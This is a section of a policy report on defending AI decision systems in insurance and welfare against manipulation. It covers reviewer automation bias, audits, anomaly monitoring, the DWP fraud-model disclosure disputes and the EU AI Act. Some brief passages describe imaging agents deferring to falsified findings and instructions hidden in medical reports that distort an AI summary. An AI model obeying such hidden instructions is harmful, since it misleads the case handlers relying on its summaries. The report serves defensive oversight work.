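The most common proposal is that people should judge a case before they see the AI's answer. Agudo's team tested this in its first experiment, in which 150 lay people read witness statements in three criminal cases and the supposed AI was wrong about the third. Those who judged first were more accurate. But in the heart-sound study, participants who judged first did worse in the last block, with 52% correct against 65%. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues found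 no significant overall difference between the two orders among 70 physicians, who scored 82% when they went first, 85% when the AI did and 75% without it.

Changing the order is therefore not a dependable safeguard by itself. It does record what the reviewer thought before seeing the machine's answer, and that record may be more useful than the revised answer. When the reviewer and the machine disagree, an insurer could send the case to a second person who has seen neither answer, rather than ask the reviewer to settle it.

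Software that gives a second opinion also has to do so without seeing the first. In a sample of cases from Everett's trial, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it was given them first, and in 3% when it wasn't. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) tested AI agents that read medical images and found that their deference to false findings varied with the supposed source.

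Checking against separate evidence has the best support. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people reviewing work by AI agents that contained planted faults. In 40 instances, participants tested for a risk based on the task's requirements, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the fault. Participants recognised it in 30 instances and fixed it in 26. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a simulation in which reviewers corrected a wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up the line exposing it. All 16 errors that got through came from reviews where they did not look it up. When reviewers were told that 3% of drafts were faulty, but the true rate was 30%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews.

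For an insurer, looking something up could mean getting the result from the laboratory that ran the test, but rereading the hospital's letter more carefully wouldn't count. Reviewers also need time to do this, and a quota of 50 claims an hour leaves them 72 seconds per claim.

Warnings can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians considered six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained planted errors in half the cases. Some physicians also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which of the two warnings helped. The light also might not turn red if all the models were given the same falsified record.

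Organisations can test their reviewers by planting known errors in the work and counting how many they catch, as Neely (2026) proposes in a consultant's essay, *A human in the loop is not a control*. They also need to measure the share of correct outputs that reviewers reject. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI was right 75% of the time and people overrode it in 30.5% of trials. Rejections of correct advice made up 20.8 of those 30.5 percentage points. People rejected about 39% of the wrong advice (9.7 / 25) and 28% of the right advice (20.8 / 75), so they did only slightly better than someone overriding at random.

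*Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are. An agency should base planted errors on its threat model, keep them rare, and make sure none of them leads to a payment.

### Signals that only show up across many cases

A reviewer who sees one case at a time can't tell when many others look like it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to notice problems across many cases, using tools that track changes in how often conditions appear and in which groups. The same tracking can reveal manipulation.

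Manipulation may cause scores to bunch on the favourable side of a cut-off. Suppose a benefits agency investigates claims that score 10 or more for fraud risk. In a normal month about 380 claims score 9 and 360 score 10, but this month 500 score 9 and 260 score 10. Chance variation in a count of 380 is about √380, or 19, so an excess of 120 is roughly six times that. Some bunching is innocent, because honest people also keep their savings below a published limit. The agency can investigate further by moving its cut-off without announcing the change. If the bunch moves too, somebody is learning where the cut-off is from the results.

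A hospital's codes may also shift suddenly. Suppose it classed 20% of 1,000 admissions as complex last quarter and 26% of 1,000 this quarter. The size of the shift relative to chance is

z = (0.26 − 0.20) / √(2 × 0.23 × 0.77 / 1,000) ≈ 3.2

where 0.23 is the average of the two shares. A rise this large happens by chance about once in 1,400 comparisons, so an insurer that monitors 5,000 hospitals would see three or four every quarter with nothing behind them. A new AI scribe or a new specialist ward could also cause one. The insurer should next check whether treatment changed along with the codes, as the Blue Cross association did with transfusions and intensive care.

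Repeated, nearly identical submissions can mean that someone is mass-producing claims or testing the system. Software can split two documents into overlapping runs of five words and calculate

similarity = runs in both documents / runs in either document

If two case notes each have 200 distinct runs and share 150, their similarity is 150 / 250 = 0.6. Notes from clinics that use templates will also score highly, and a language model can reword a false note to score low. The insurer should therefore also compare devices, bank accounts and submission times. It should look especially closely at any series of claims that differ in one field at a time, because that is how somebody would find out which change works.

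The organisation can also run a second model in the background and have staff review the cases where the two models disagree. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claims are manipulated, and the models disagree on 60% of these and on 3% of honest claims. Staff would review 600 manipulated claims and 2,970 honest ones, so about 17% of the claims they reviewed would be manipulated, compared with 1% if they picked claims at random. This works less well if both models share a design or a foundation model, because the same altered image may fool both. It is harder to fool both models if the second uses different evidence, such as pharmacy records instead of the hospital's notes.

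### Why some audits have to be random

Monitoring finds only the kinds of manipulation that someone thought to look for. A fraud group that learns what triggers an investigation can avoid those triggers, and the agency will then record less fraud even if the group commits as much as before.

A random audit gives every case the same chance of selection, whatever its score. The arithmetic behind the rule of three also gives the number of cases to audit. If 1% of cases are manipulated, 299 random cases have a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹). The same chance requires 59 cases if 5% are manipulated and 2,995 if 0.1% are.

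The size of the caseload hardly matters, so a sample of 299 works as well for a million claims as for 50,000. But the calculation assumes that auditors recognise manipulation whenever they see it. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding any falls from 95% to about 78%, and they would need 598 cases to bring it back to 95%. Audits therefore have to check more than the file, for example by phoning the patient, and the auditor shouldn't see the model's score or know whether the case was chosen at random.

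Finding one manipulated claim is also easier than estimating how many there are. Three manipulated claims among 299 would suggest a rate of 1%, but the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 3%. If a hospital submits 1% of all claims, a national sample of 299 will include about three of its claims, which is too few to assess that hospital. An insurer worried about large hospitals therefore needs a separate sample from each.

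SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, already has quality-control data on payment errors, which *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) cites in its simulation study. AI can make such checks cheaper, but *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that human labels remain important for establishing the true rate, because the AI's errors would otherwise distort the estimate.

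Targeted audits still recover more money per hour than random ones. An agency with time for 2,000 audits a month might use 1,700 for flagged cases and 300 for randomly selected cases. If a random audit finds manipulation that no signal had flagged, the agency learns what its monitoring is missing.

### Letting the system decline to decide

A system can pass doubtful cases to a person instead of answering, which researchers call abstention. This avoids some errors and can make gaming the system less worthwhile.

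*When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) analysed this with a simple model, which can be illustrated with a benefits agency. Applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and applicants whose true score is above 50 deserve the payment. Each applicant can raise their score by at most 25 points.

- If the system approves everyone who shows 50 or more, applicants with true scores from 25 to 50 raise them and get the money. That is a quarter of all applicants.
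- If the system approves only scores of 75 or more and sends those between 25 and 75 to staff, nobody below 50 can afford to reach 75. The undeserving quarter stop gaming, because it no longer pays, and go to staff instead.

If sending a case to staff is 0.3 times as bad as a wrong decision, the agency's total loss falls from the equivalent of 25 wrong decisions per 100 applicants to 7.5. However, applicants whose true scores are between 50 and 75 now have to exaggerate to get an automatic approval, the same flaw as in Hardt and colleagues' solution. When manipulation is very easy, sending cases to staff doesn't deter it and can lead undeserving applicants to falsify more.

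The model also assumes that an applicant gains nothing from a referral. If staff approve most referred cases, a manipulator could aim for the middle band, so the deterrent depends on how good the human review is.

People can also misinterpret a missing prediction. Jabbour and colleagues hid the AI's wrong predictions from some clinicians and told them that the model was deferring to them. Their treatment accuracy was 55%, compared with 50% when clinicians saw the wrong predictions and 62% without AI. Unnecessary treatment returned to its normal level, but clinicians failed to give 42% of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31% without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never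 used such tools and by 2 among those who had, although the study was too small to test that difference.

The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A system in real use has to rely on its own estimate of uncertainty, and Finlayson and colleagues altered images so that classifiers gave wrong answers with complete confidence. Withholding uncertain predictions is therefore more useful against people who push a case just over a decision threshold than against someone who can compute an attack on the model.

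### Responding to a discovered manipulation

When an organisation finds a manipulated case, staff should save the evidence before fixing the model. This includes the original input, the output, the version of the model and its instructions, the cut-off in force, and what the reviewer saw and did. They should keep a copy of the old model because nobody can reproduce the error on the new one. Hashes of the saved files help to show later that nobody has altered them. The organisation may also have a legal deadline for reporting the incident.

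The next decision is whether to keep the system running. Turning off automatic approvals for the affected type of case may be enough. A full return to manual work takes more people than most organisations have to spare. If an agency decides 2,000 claims a day and each takes 20 minutes by hand, it needs about 95 people working seven hours a day. Those people also have to remember how to do the work by hand. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI erodes the skills that oversight depends on. Regular shifts without the software would maintain those skills and show how long the manual process takes.

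Investigators should next search past decisions for the same trick, since the first case discovered is rarely the first that occurred, but they should expect false alarms. Suppose 400 of 200,000 past claims used the trick, and the search finds 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 380 manipulated claims and 1,996 honest ones, so 84% of the people flagged would have done nothing wrong. A person needs to check independent evidence before the agency demands any money back. Checking a random sample of the unflagged claims would show whether the search missed a variation of the trick. The organisation should also remove the false outcomes from its training data.

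Manipulation can harm people beyond the organisation that lost money. A patient who got the wrong treatment because of an altered scan needs to know first. Someone whose identity a fraudster used may have a debt in their name, and honest applicants may have lost out if the manipulation used up a limited budget or places on a waiting list. Other organisations using the same model also need a warning. Notices to individuals should include what happened to their case and how to have a human review it, but need not include how the manipulation worked.

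Tighter controls fall mostly on honest people because they far outnumber those who commit fraud. *Catch me if you can* (2025) points out that people who commit benefit fraud are often vulnerable themselves and that penalties can deepen their hardship. Wrongly accused claimants can suffer the same hardship. Australia's Robodebt scheme followed a promise to recover overpaid and fraudulent benefits. Using data matching, automation and private debt collectors, the government pursued people for money they didn't owe (Moynihan, *Robodebt*). Correcting such mistakes can take years. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) describes a system that made automated fraud findings from 2013 to 2015, which courts and legislators reversed between 2017 and 2024.

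Reviewers may be least likely to correct the errors that hurt honest people. In *젊고 똑똑할수록 AI에 더 잘 낚인다?*, 장 reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers saw a mark of 5 on an answer worth 8. Their own marks were 22% further from the correct mark when they thought the 5 came from AI than when they thought it came from a colleague. They corrected marks that were too high equally in both cases. If benefits staff react the same way, they will be more likely to let a wrongful refusal stand when AI made it.

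An agency that tightens its controls should therefore audit a random sample of refusals as well as approvals, and keep paying existing claimants while it checks them unless it has specific evidence against them. It should also set an end date for the tighter controls. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* describes how New York's AI fraud detection for unemployment insurance began as a crisis measure and became permanent through routine, without outside intervention.

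## Deciding what to disclose and to whom

An organisation that has investigated a manipulation has to decide whom to tell how someone fooled its system. It also has to decide who should know other details of the system, such as which data it uses, how often it is wrong and what raises a score. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has spent years in disputes over how much to reveal about its fraud models, including the one for Universal Credit advances.

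### The case for secrecy

In April 2022, Jake Hurfurt of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch asked DWP for its data protection assessments of anti-fraud work that used profiling or machine learning. DWP refused. UK freedom of information law lets public bodies withhold information whose release would make crime harder to prevent, if the public interest favours secrecy. DWP released redacted copies in February 2023 and more during a hearing in May 2024, but Hurfurt lost his appeal for the rest in March 2026.

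The First-tier Tribunal's *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026) gives the strongest version of DWP's argument against disclosure. Criminals change their behaviour when they learn where an agency is looking, as a thief picks a street without cameras. One DWP witness said that organised crime works like a business and would adjust its methods. Details that look harmless can also help criminals when combined. The date of an assessment reveals nothing by itself, but together with the assessment's subject it may reveal how far a project has got and which software it uses. The name of a team could make a scam message to claimants more convincing. DWP can't know what criminals have already gathered or take information back after releasing it.

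A fraud group can profit from even a small advantage. If it submits 1,000 false requests for the average advance of about £570, and a new detail raises its success rate from 5% to 7%, it receives 20 more payments, worth about £11,400.

The tribunal accepted most of this argument, but the evidence for it was thin. DWP pointed to two groups of convicted fraudsters. One had used stolen identities, and the other had used fake documents to make false claims worth £53.9 million, trying again whenever DWP turned them down. Nothing suggested that either group had used information about how DWP processes data. DWP had published little for them to use, so this doesn't show that secrecy is useless. But the tribunal declined to give DWP's own opinion significant weight, and noted that DWP keeps no register of what it has already released. Without one, DWP can't easily tell what a new detail would reveal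 when combined with earlier disclosures.

### What came out about bias

After testing the advances model for bias, DWP reported no immediate concerns but did not publish its analysis, according to *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The charity later obtained an internal version under freedom of information law. That version showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

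In July 2025, DWP published an assessment with figures comparing how often the model referred each group to staff and how often staff then refused the advance. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Group | Compared with | Referral by the model | Refusal after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
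| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred the youngest claimants more often, and staff also refused more of those it referred, which DWP takes as a sign that it was finding fraud. For people aged 55 to 65 it referred far more requests, but staff refused a smaller share of them. Count a referral as a false alarm if staff then approve the advance. If R is the referral ratio, C is the refusal ratio and p is the share of the comparison group's referrals that staff refuse, the ratio of false alarms is

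R × (1 − Cp) / (1 − p)

The assessment doesn't give p, but the result is greater than R whenever C is below 1. People aged 55 to 65 were therefore more than 2.8 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to face a false alarm, and about 3.3 times as likely if p was 30%. False alarms typically delayed honest claimants by one day. DWP said it would retrain the model. Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could test, because too few flagged claimants had answered its equality questions.

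The assessment also lets outsiders check DWP's claim that the model is 2.9 times as effective as a random sample. DWP says it built the sample by combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that means half of each, and staff refuse a share p of the high-risk requests and q of the low-risk ones, the model is p / ((p + q)/2) times as effective as the sample, which can't exceed 2. DWP must have taken the same fraction of each group or weighted the results, and it should say which. Outsiders can ask this without helping anyone commit fraud.

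DWP also kept secret some facts in its favour that it could have published at the start. The campaign group Foxglove and the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People spent three years investigating another of its fraud algorithms. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that caseworkers received a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases and never saw the scores. Foxglove concluded that, as far as it could tell, the algorithm was not causing unfair investigations of disabled people.

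Parliament hasn't found it much easier to get figures. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were correct, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP doesn't use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". It gave none of the rates, although the advances model does refer requests to staff for a check before payment. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that DWP was testing another model to select existing claims for review and would keep some of the criteria confidential.

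### Replies to the secrecy argument

Cofone and Strandburg warn that secrecy can also hide poor design. In their example, New York City's school admissions lottery, parents can't influence the random numbers that partly decide the outcome, yet officials defend the secrecy partly by saying that parents would game the system. Cofone and Strandburg would start by disclosing a system's error profile, meaning how its errors divide between wrongly favourable and wrongly unfavourable decisions, and between groups. If the errors were very unevenly divided, the organisation would have to justify that or disclose more.

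HM Revenue and Customs, the UK tax authority, stopped child benefit for 23,794 parents in an automated drive against fraud. Polish Express' *Algorytm niesłusznie odbiera zasiłki. Ciemna strona brytyjskich świadczeń*, relaying figures from the Guardian, reports that 17,048 of them were entitled to the money, just over 1,100 were not, and about 5,500 cases were unresolved. About 94% of the parents in resolved cases were therefore entitled to the benefit. One had lost it after missing a flight because their child had a seizure at check-in. These counts are strong evidence that the checks were unreliable, and they would not help someone wrongly claiming from abroad to avoid detection.

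Campaigners add that people can't game traits they can't change. Alexandra Sinclair, then at the Public Law Project, made this point about nationality in the Law Society Gazette in 2023, after the Home Office had refused to publish details of a tool that sorted visa applications. Amnesty International says the same of race and disability, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny*. This is true of a claimant's own identity, but a group with a thousand stolen identities can choose which ones to use. Even DWP's published ratios by age could help the group choose, though probably only slightly, because the score also depends on the rest of the request and a sudden shift towards one age group would itself be a warning sign. Publishing error rates therefore carries a small risk, although Cofone and Strandburg suggest it carries none.

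Sinclair also argues that agencies can safely disclose facts they verify, and can list a model's features without giving their weights. The facts have to be checked against an independent source, since the group behind the £53.9 million fraud supplied its own false documents. Listing features without weights is safer than publishing both, but people can often guess whether a feature raises or lowers the risk score. For example, most fraudsters would already know that a bank account opened yesterday looks riskier than an old one.

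Some organisations rely on trade secrecy instead. Cofone and Strandburg consider this a weak argument for withholding information when a public body builds its own model, as DWP did for advances, because taxpayers have already paid for the work and no competitor can take its customers. The argument is also weak when a supplier builds a system to order, because the price can cover the supplier's costs. Before signing the contract, a buyer should settle what it may disclose.

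### When hiding the rule makes decisions worse

An organisation may gain from publishing its decision rule even if people respond strategically. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, modelled an employer that wants skilled staff but can't observe skill. The employer sees two features of each applicant. One, such as training, makes people more productive and is easier for skilled applicants to acquire. The other is only correlated with skill, and anyone can fake it with almost no effort.

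Suppose skilled programmers often list chess as a hobby, and an employer uses this to decide whom to hire. While the employer keeps the rule secret, skilled applicants can get hired without further training. If it publishes the rule, everyone lists chess, and skilled applicants need another way to stand out. Suppose the job is worth £3,000 to an applicant, and a training course costs skilled applicants £1,000 in money and effort but costs others £4,000. Only the skilled applicants will take the course. The employer can then tell the two groups apart and gets better-trained staff, but the skilled applicants are £1,000 worse off. Wang and colleagues found that in most cases where the firm preferred transparency, the applicants preferred secrecy.

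Their result requires a relevant feature that people can honestly improve. It also assumes that the employer and applicants reach an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour. These conditions could hold in lending, because borrowers can pay off their debts. They fit benefit fraud poorly, because someone using a stolen identity has no honest way to become entitled to the money.

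Ghalme and colleagues' 2021 paper *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, which Cofone and Strandburg cite, measures how much accuracy an organisation loses by hiding a rule designed to withstand gaming:

price of opacity = error rate when the rule is hidden − error rate when it is published

The earlier billing example shows how hiding the cut-off can increase errors. The insurer required 12 points instead of 10, and its decisions were correct only because providers whose patients scored 10 or 11 added a 2-point false code. If those providers think the cut-off is 10, they add nothing and the insurer wrongly refuses them. If true scores are spread evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to 19, the error rate rises from zero to 10%.

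Secrecy can help if the insurer hasn't allowed for gaming. Suppose it simply requires 10 points. Providers who know this will add a code for patients who score 8 or 9, which also produces an error rate of 10%. If they mistakenly think the cut-off is 12, they won't add a code for these patients, because one wouldn't be enough, and there will be no errors. The argument for transparency is therefore strongest when the organisation has designed its rule on the assumption that people will know it, and when those who can't see the rule try to work it out from other people's results.

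Most agencies also change their rules as they learn. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied a series of decisions in which people can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. Each older rule counts γ times as much as the one that replaced it. If γ is 0.9, the most recent past rule makes up only about a tenth of the average, so people keep reacting to rules the agency has dropped. In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the agency's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), or 10 in this example. In other situations, the multiplier is the largest number of different true cases that people can make look identical.

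Shao and colleagues assume that a perfect rule exists, that people know the past rules, and that the agency learns the truth after each decision. They also measure the worst case rather than a typical one. University admissions fit these assumptions reasonably well, because universities often publish past cut-offs. DWP fits them poorly, because it keeps its old rules secret too and never learns about the fraud its staff miss. All three results refute the idea that secrecy always makes decisions more accurate, but none is a good reason to publish the weights of a fraud model.

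### Who should see what

Cofone and Strandburg propose varying disclosure by audience, and DWP has done so at least once. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into concerns that the advances model discriminated by nationality. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that DWP shared classified information with IMA staff, including on a site visit, and that this satisfied them that nationality was not a risk factor in the model.

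The model can still refer non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, because other details in a claim may correlate with nationality. Overseers need both the list of features and the error rates, because they could miss the disparity with only the list and couldn't find its cause with only the error rates. At least one overseer should also be able to run the model on cases that the agency didn't choose.

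The table suggests who should see what for a fraud-scoring system like this one, beyond whatever registers and explanation rights the law requires.

| Information | Public | Affected person | Auditor | Regulator | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Applicants can't exploit it |
| Data sources | Types of source | The records about them | All, with the timing of checks | All, with the timing of checks | People can correct errors, but timing would help fraudsters |
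| Error rates by group | Rates and counts for large groups | Same as the public | Individual cases | Counts, and cases on request | They expose poor design at little risk |
| Feature list | Features that the agency verifies independently | Also the facts behind a refusal | Full list | Full list | Lies are less likely to change verified features |
| Weights | No | No | Yes, with a working copy | On request | A fraudster could calculate the best lie |
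| Thresholds | No | No | Yes, with past values | Yes | They show how far a score must fall |
| Security test results | Who tested, when, and for what types of attack | Notice if a fault affected their case | Full report | Full report and repair dates | Attackers can use a fault until someone fixes it |

DWP publishes the advances model's purpose, but its official record withholds 17 fields, including how often it uses the model. Withholding the frequency protects little, because Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that the model scored about a million people in a year. Civil Service World reports that people can appeal a freedom of information refusal they think is unjustified, but can't appeal when a department uses the same exemption to leave a field out of a transparency record.

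A person whose request the agency refuses needs to know which facts counted against them, so that they can correct any that are wrong. *No data, no problem* (Olejniczak, 2023) describes a court case over the DWP's unpublished guidance on when it would waive repayment of an overpaid benefit. The secrecy had prevented claimants from fully understanding the policy or arguing their case. People don't need their risk scores to correct errors or argue their case, and a group that submits many applications could use the scores to find out which lies work.

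Whether to disclose a system's features is the hardest decision, but an agency can test the risk. It could give one group of testers everything already public and a second group the same material plus the proposed list of features. Each group could then submit 300 false applications to a copy of the system. If the first group succeeds 30 times and the second 36 times, the difference could easily be chance. If the second succeeds 75 times, the agency has a good reason to withhold the list. Because both groups start with everything already public, the test also addresses DWP's concern that small details can add up.

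Agencies sometimes publish only some of the signs they check for. Under new powers, DWP will tell banks which signs of ineligibility to look for in claimants' accounts. Flanagan reports in *Can the DWP really check your bank account?* that DWP has published only two of these signs. One is having savings of more than £16,000 while claiming Universal Credit. That limit is already set in law, so publishing the sign reveals nothing new.

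The case for secrecy is strongest for security test results. Even Hurfurt agreed that DWP should withhold details of its cyber security. In November 2026 an attack disrupted some of DWP's online services, and the prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled it, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. An auditor who receives the full test report should therefore read it on the agency's premises or store it as securely as the agency does.

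### Reporting a weakness from outside

Outside researchers also find weaknesses, and need a safe way to report them. Software companies commonly use coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the owner privately, the owner fixes the fault, and the finder publishes afterwards or when an agreed deadline passes, often after 90 days. An agency could adapt this to a system that makes or informs decisions:

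1. Publish a contact address and a policy that covers manipulated decisions as well as break-ins. Someone who finds that a false entry lowers a fraud score hasn't broken into anything, and an IT security team might turn the report away.
2. Promise not to pursue researchers who follow the policy, and offer them a test copy with invented claimants. Trying the trick on a live claim could be fraud.
3. Acknowledge the report within days, reproduce the fault, and tell the supplier, which should warn its other customers.
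4. Limit the harm while working on a repair, as after any manipulation that the agency discovers itself.
5. Agree a publication date. The researcher can then describe the type of fault and its measured effect, but should hold back working examples while other organisations remain exposed.

Retraining and retesting a model may take longer than 90 days, and some weaknesses, such as adversarial examples, have no complete fix. A deadline is still useful because it stops an agency from ignoring the report. The agency can also often block the attack without repairing the model. An insurer, for example, can start checking scans against the hashes from the imaging machine. If fraudsters are already exploiting the weakness, waiting mainly protects them, and the agency should warn other users of the model immediately.

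## Showing that a system meets the law

An agency that keeps its security test results from the public still has to justify its system to regulators. The most detailed rules are in the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and was amended in July 2026. The Act places most duties on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and fewer on the deployer, which uses the system and may be a hospital or agency. An agency that builds its own system is both provider and deployer.

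### Which systems count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two routes to high-risk status. On the first, a system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. Software that reads scans for diagnosis normally qualifies this way, through medical-device law. On the second, the system's use appears in Annex III of the Act, which lists:

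- public authorities' decisions about benefits and healthcare
- judging whether individuals are creditworthy
- risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance
- sorting emergency calls and patients by urgency
- some police uses, such as judging whether evidence is reliable
- some border uses, such as assessing the risk a traveller poses or helping to examine visa applications.

A system can be high-risk even when a person makes the decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treats software as high-risk even if it only flags benefit applications for possible fraud, because a flag can delay or end a payment. The Department for Work and Pensions' advances model works this way, so it would be high-risk if an EU agency used it. The guidance dates from May 2026 and was still a draft in November, according to Legal 500's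 *AI In HR* (2026).

The insurance entry mentions risk assessment and pricing, but not decisions on whether to pay claims. A private insurer's claims software may therefore fall outside it, while a public health insurer's approval software would come under the healthcare entry. The two insurers could have quite different duties even if they deal with the same hospitals, which have the same reasons to inflate the codes they submit to each.

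A provider can also argue that a listed system is exempt because it only does a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. The provider must document that judgement and register the system, and the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. One of the European Commission's examples is software that summarises medical reports for a case handler who decides on healthcare benefits, provided the handler also reviews the relevant parts of the reports. An exempt system like this can still be well worth manipulating, because a hidden instruction in a report could distort the summary and a busy handler may not look at the original.

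### Fraud detection and identity checks

The 2026 amendments kept two exceptions. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the credit entry still excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The biometrics entry still excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. According to the AI Act Explorer, this exception covers checks for access to a service, a device or a building. The border entry has a similar exception for verifying travel documents.

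The systems that forged faces and documents mainly target are largely outside the high-risk rules. The European Commission's typical example of the fraud exception is software that spots forged identity cards and bank statements. Fraud detection has to be the system's main purpose, but the exception still applies if the bank later uses the result to assess credit. The exception doesn't cover software for detecting money laundering, but such software isn't on the high-risk list anyway unless the bank also uses it to judge creditworthiness.

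The provider of an excluded system has no duty under the high-risk rules to test it against attack or declare its accuracy. A company could therefore sell European banks a document check as weak as those that failed the US government's tests, and never publish its miss rate. The credit model that relies on the check would have to meet the high-risk rules, but it would still rely on any forged documents the check missed. Other laws, such as those on data protection and money laundering, still apply, and a bank can write the missing duties into its contract.

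The fraud exception applies only to the credit entry, so software that detects fraud in benefit claims is high-risk, while software that detects it in loan applications is not. Annex III focuses on harm to the people a system assesses, which is a reasonable way to protect them but a poor guide to which systems are worth manipulating.

### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, and the provider must state the level of accuracy in the instructions. The system must also resist unauthorised outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses to change its outputs. The article names several kinds of attack, which cover some of the main routes of manipulation better than others.

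| Route | Nearest wording in Article 15 | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Altered scans or records | Inputs designed to make the model err | Good |
| Instructions hidden in documents | The same | Probably good, though the article doesn't name them |
| Poisoned training data | Data poisoning | Good |
| Tampering with a base model | Model poisoning | Good |
| Copying a model to practise on | Confidentiality attacks | Good |
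| False billing codes | None | Poor, because the model makes no mistake |
| Misleading the human reviewer | None | Article 14, on oversight, covers part of this |

A hospital that submits inflated codes is also not an unauthorised outsider, since the insurer wants it to send claims. Article 9, on risk management, may fill some of the gap because it covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but it is limited to risks that the provider can reduce through design or by giving users technical information. A careful provider would include gaming by authorised users in its risk analysis without waiting for a court to settle the point.

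Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test a system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that they chose beforehand, but the Act sets no minimum scores. One provider could promise 95% accuracy on ordinary scans, another could promise the same plus 70% accuracy under a stated attack, and both could call their figures appropriate.

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. For an honest error, a provider can estimate the probability by counting. For manipulation, the calculation has an extra term:

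expected harm = chance that someone tries × chance that the attempt works × harm if it does

Tests estimate only how likely an attack is to succeed, and only for the attacks tested. How likely someone is to attempt an attack depends on people's decisions, which may change once they hear that a system is weak. A provider can report how often an attacker with given access succeeds, but any figure for the total risk of manipulation is largely a guess.

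Some providers will have a shorter route to compliance. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July amendments, repeats a rule from the EU's 2024 law on the cybersecurity of digital products. Under this rule, a system that meets the conditions in the 2024 law counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but only to the extent that its declaration covers them. A buyer should therefore ask whether the declaration covers attacks on the model or only ordinary software flaws. The 2024 law excludes medical devices, so the maker of a scan reader can't use this route.

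### Human oversight

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, override it and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

The article doesn't specify what share of errors reviewers should catch. The doctors and students who judged heart sounds could reject the AI's answers, but they still accepted many wrong ones. A provider could supply an override button, a warning and a training course without showing that anyone will use the button when the AI is wrong. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch would be better evidence.

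The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under the law, which removes the safeguard in some of the cases where a false match could do the most harm.

### Who checks the provider

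The provider does its own assessment for most of the uses in Annex III, including benefits, credit, insurance, policing and border control. It checks its quality management and technical file, then signs a declaration that the system complies. The Osborne Clarke text lets the Commission require outside assessment for these uses later.

The provider of a biometric system on the list can choose between self-assessment and an outside assessor if it has fully applied harmonised standards or official common specifications. Otherwise, it must use an outside assessor. For products such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law, with the AI Act's requirements added to it.

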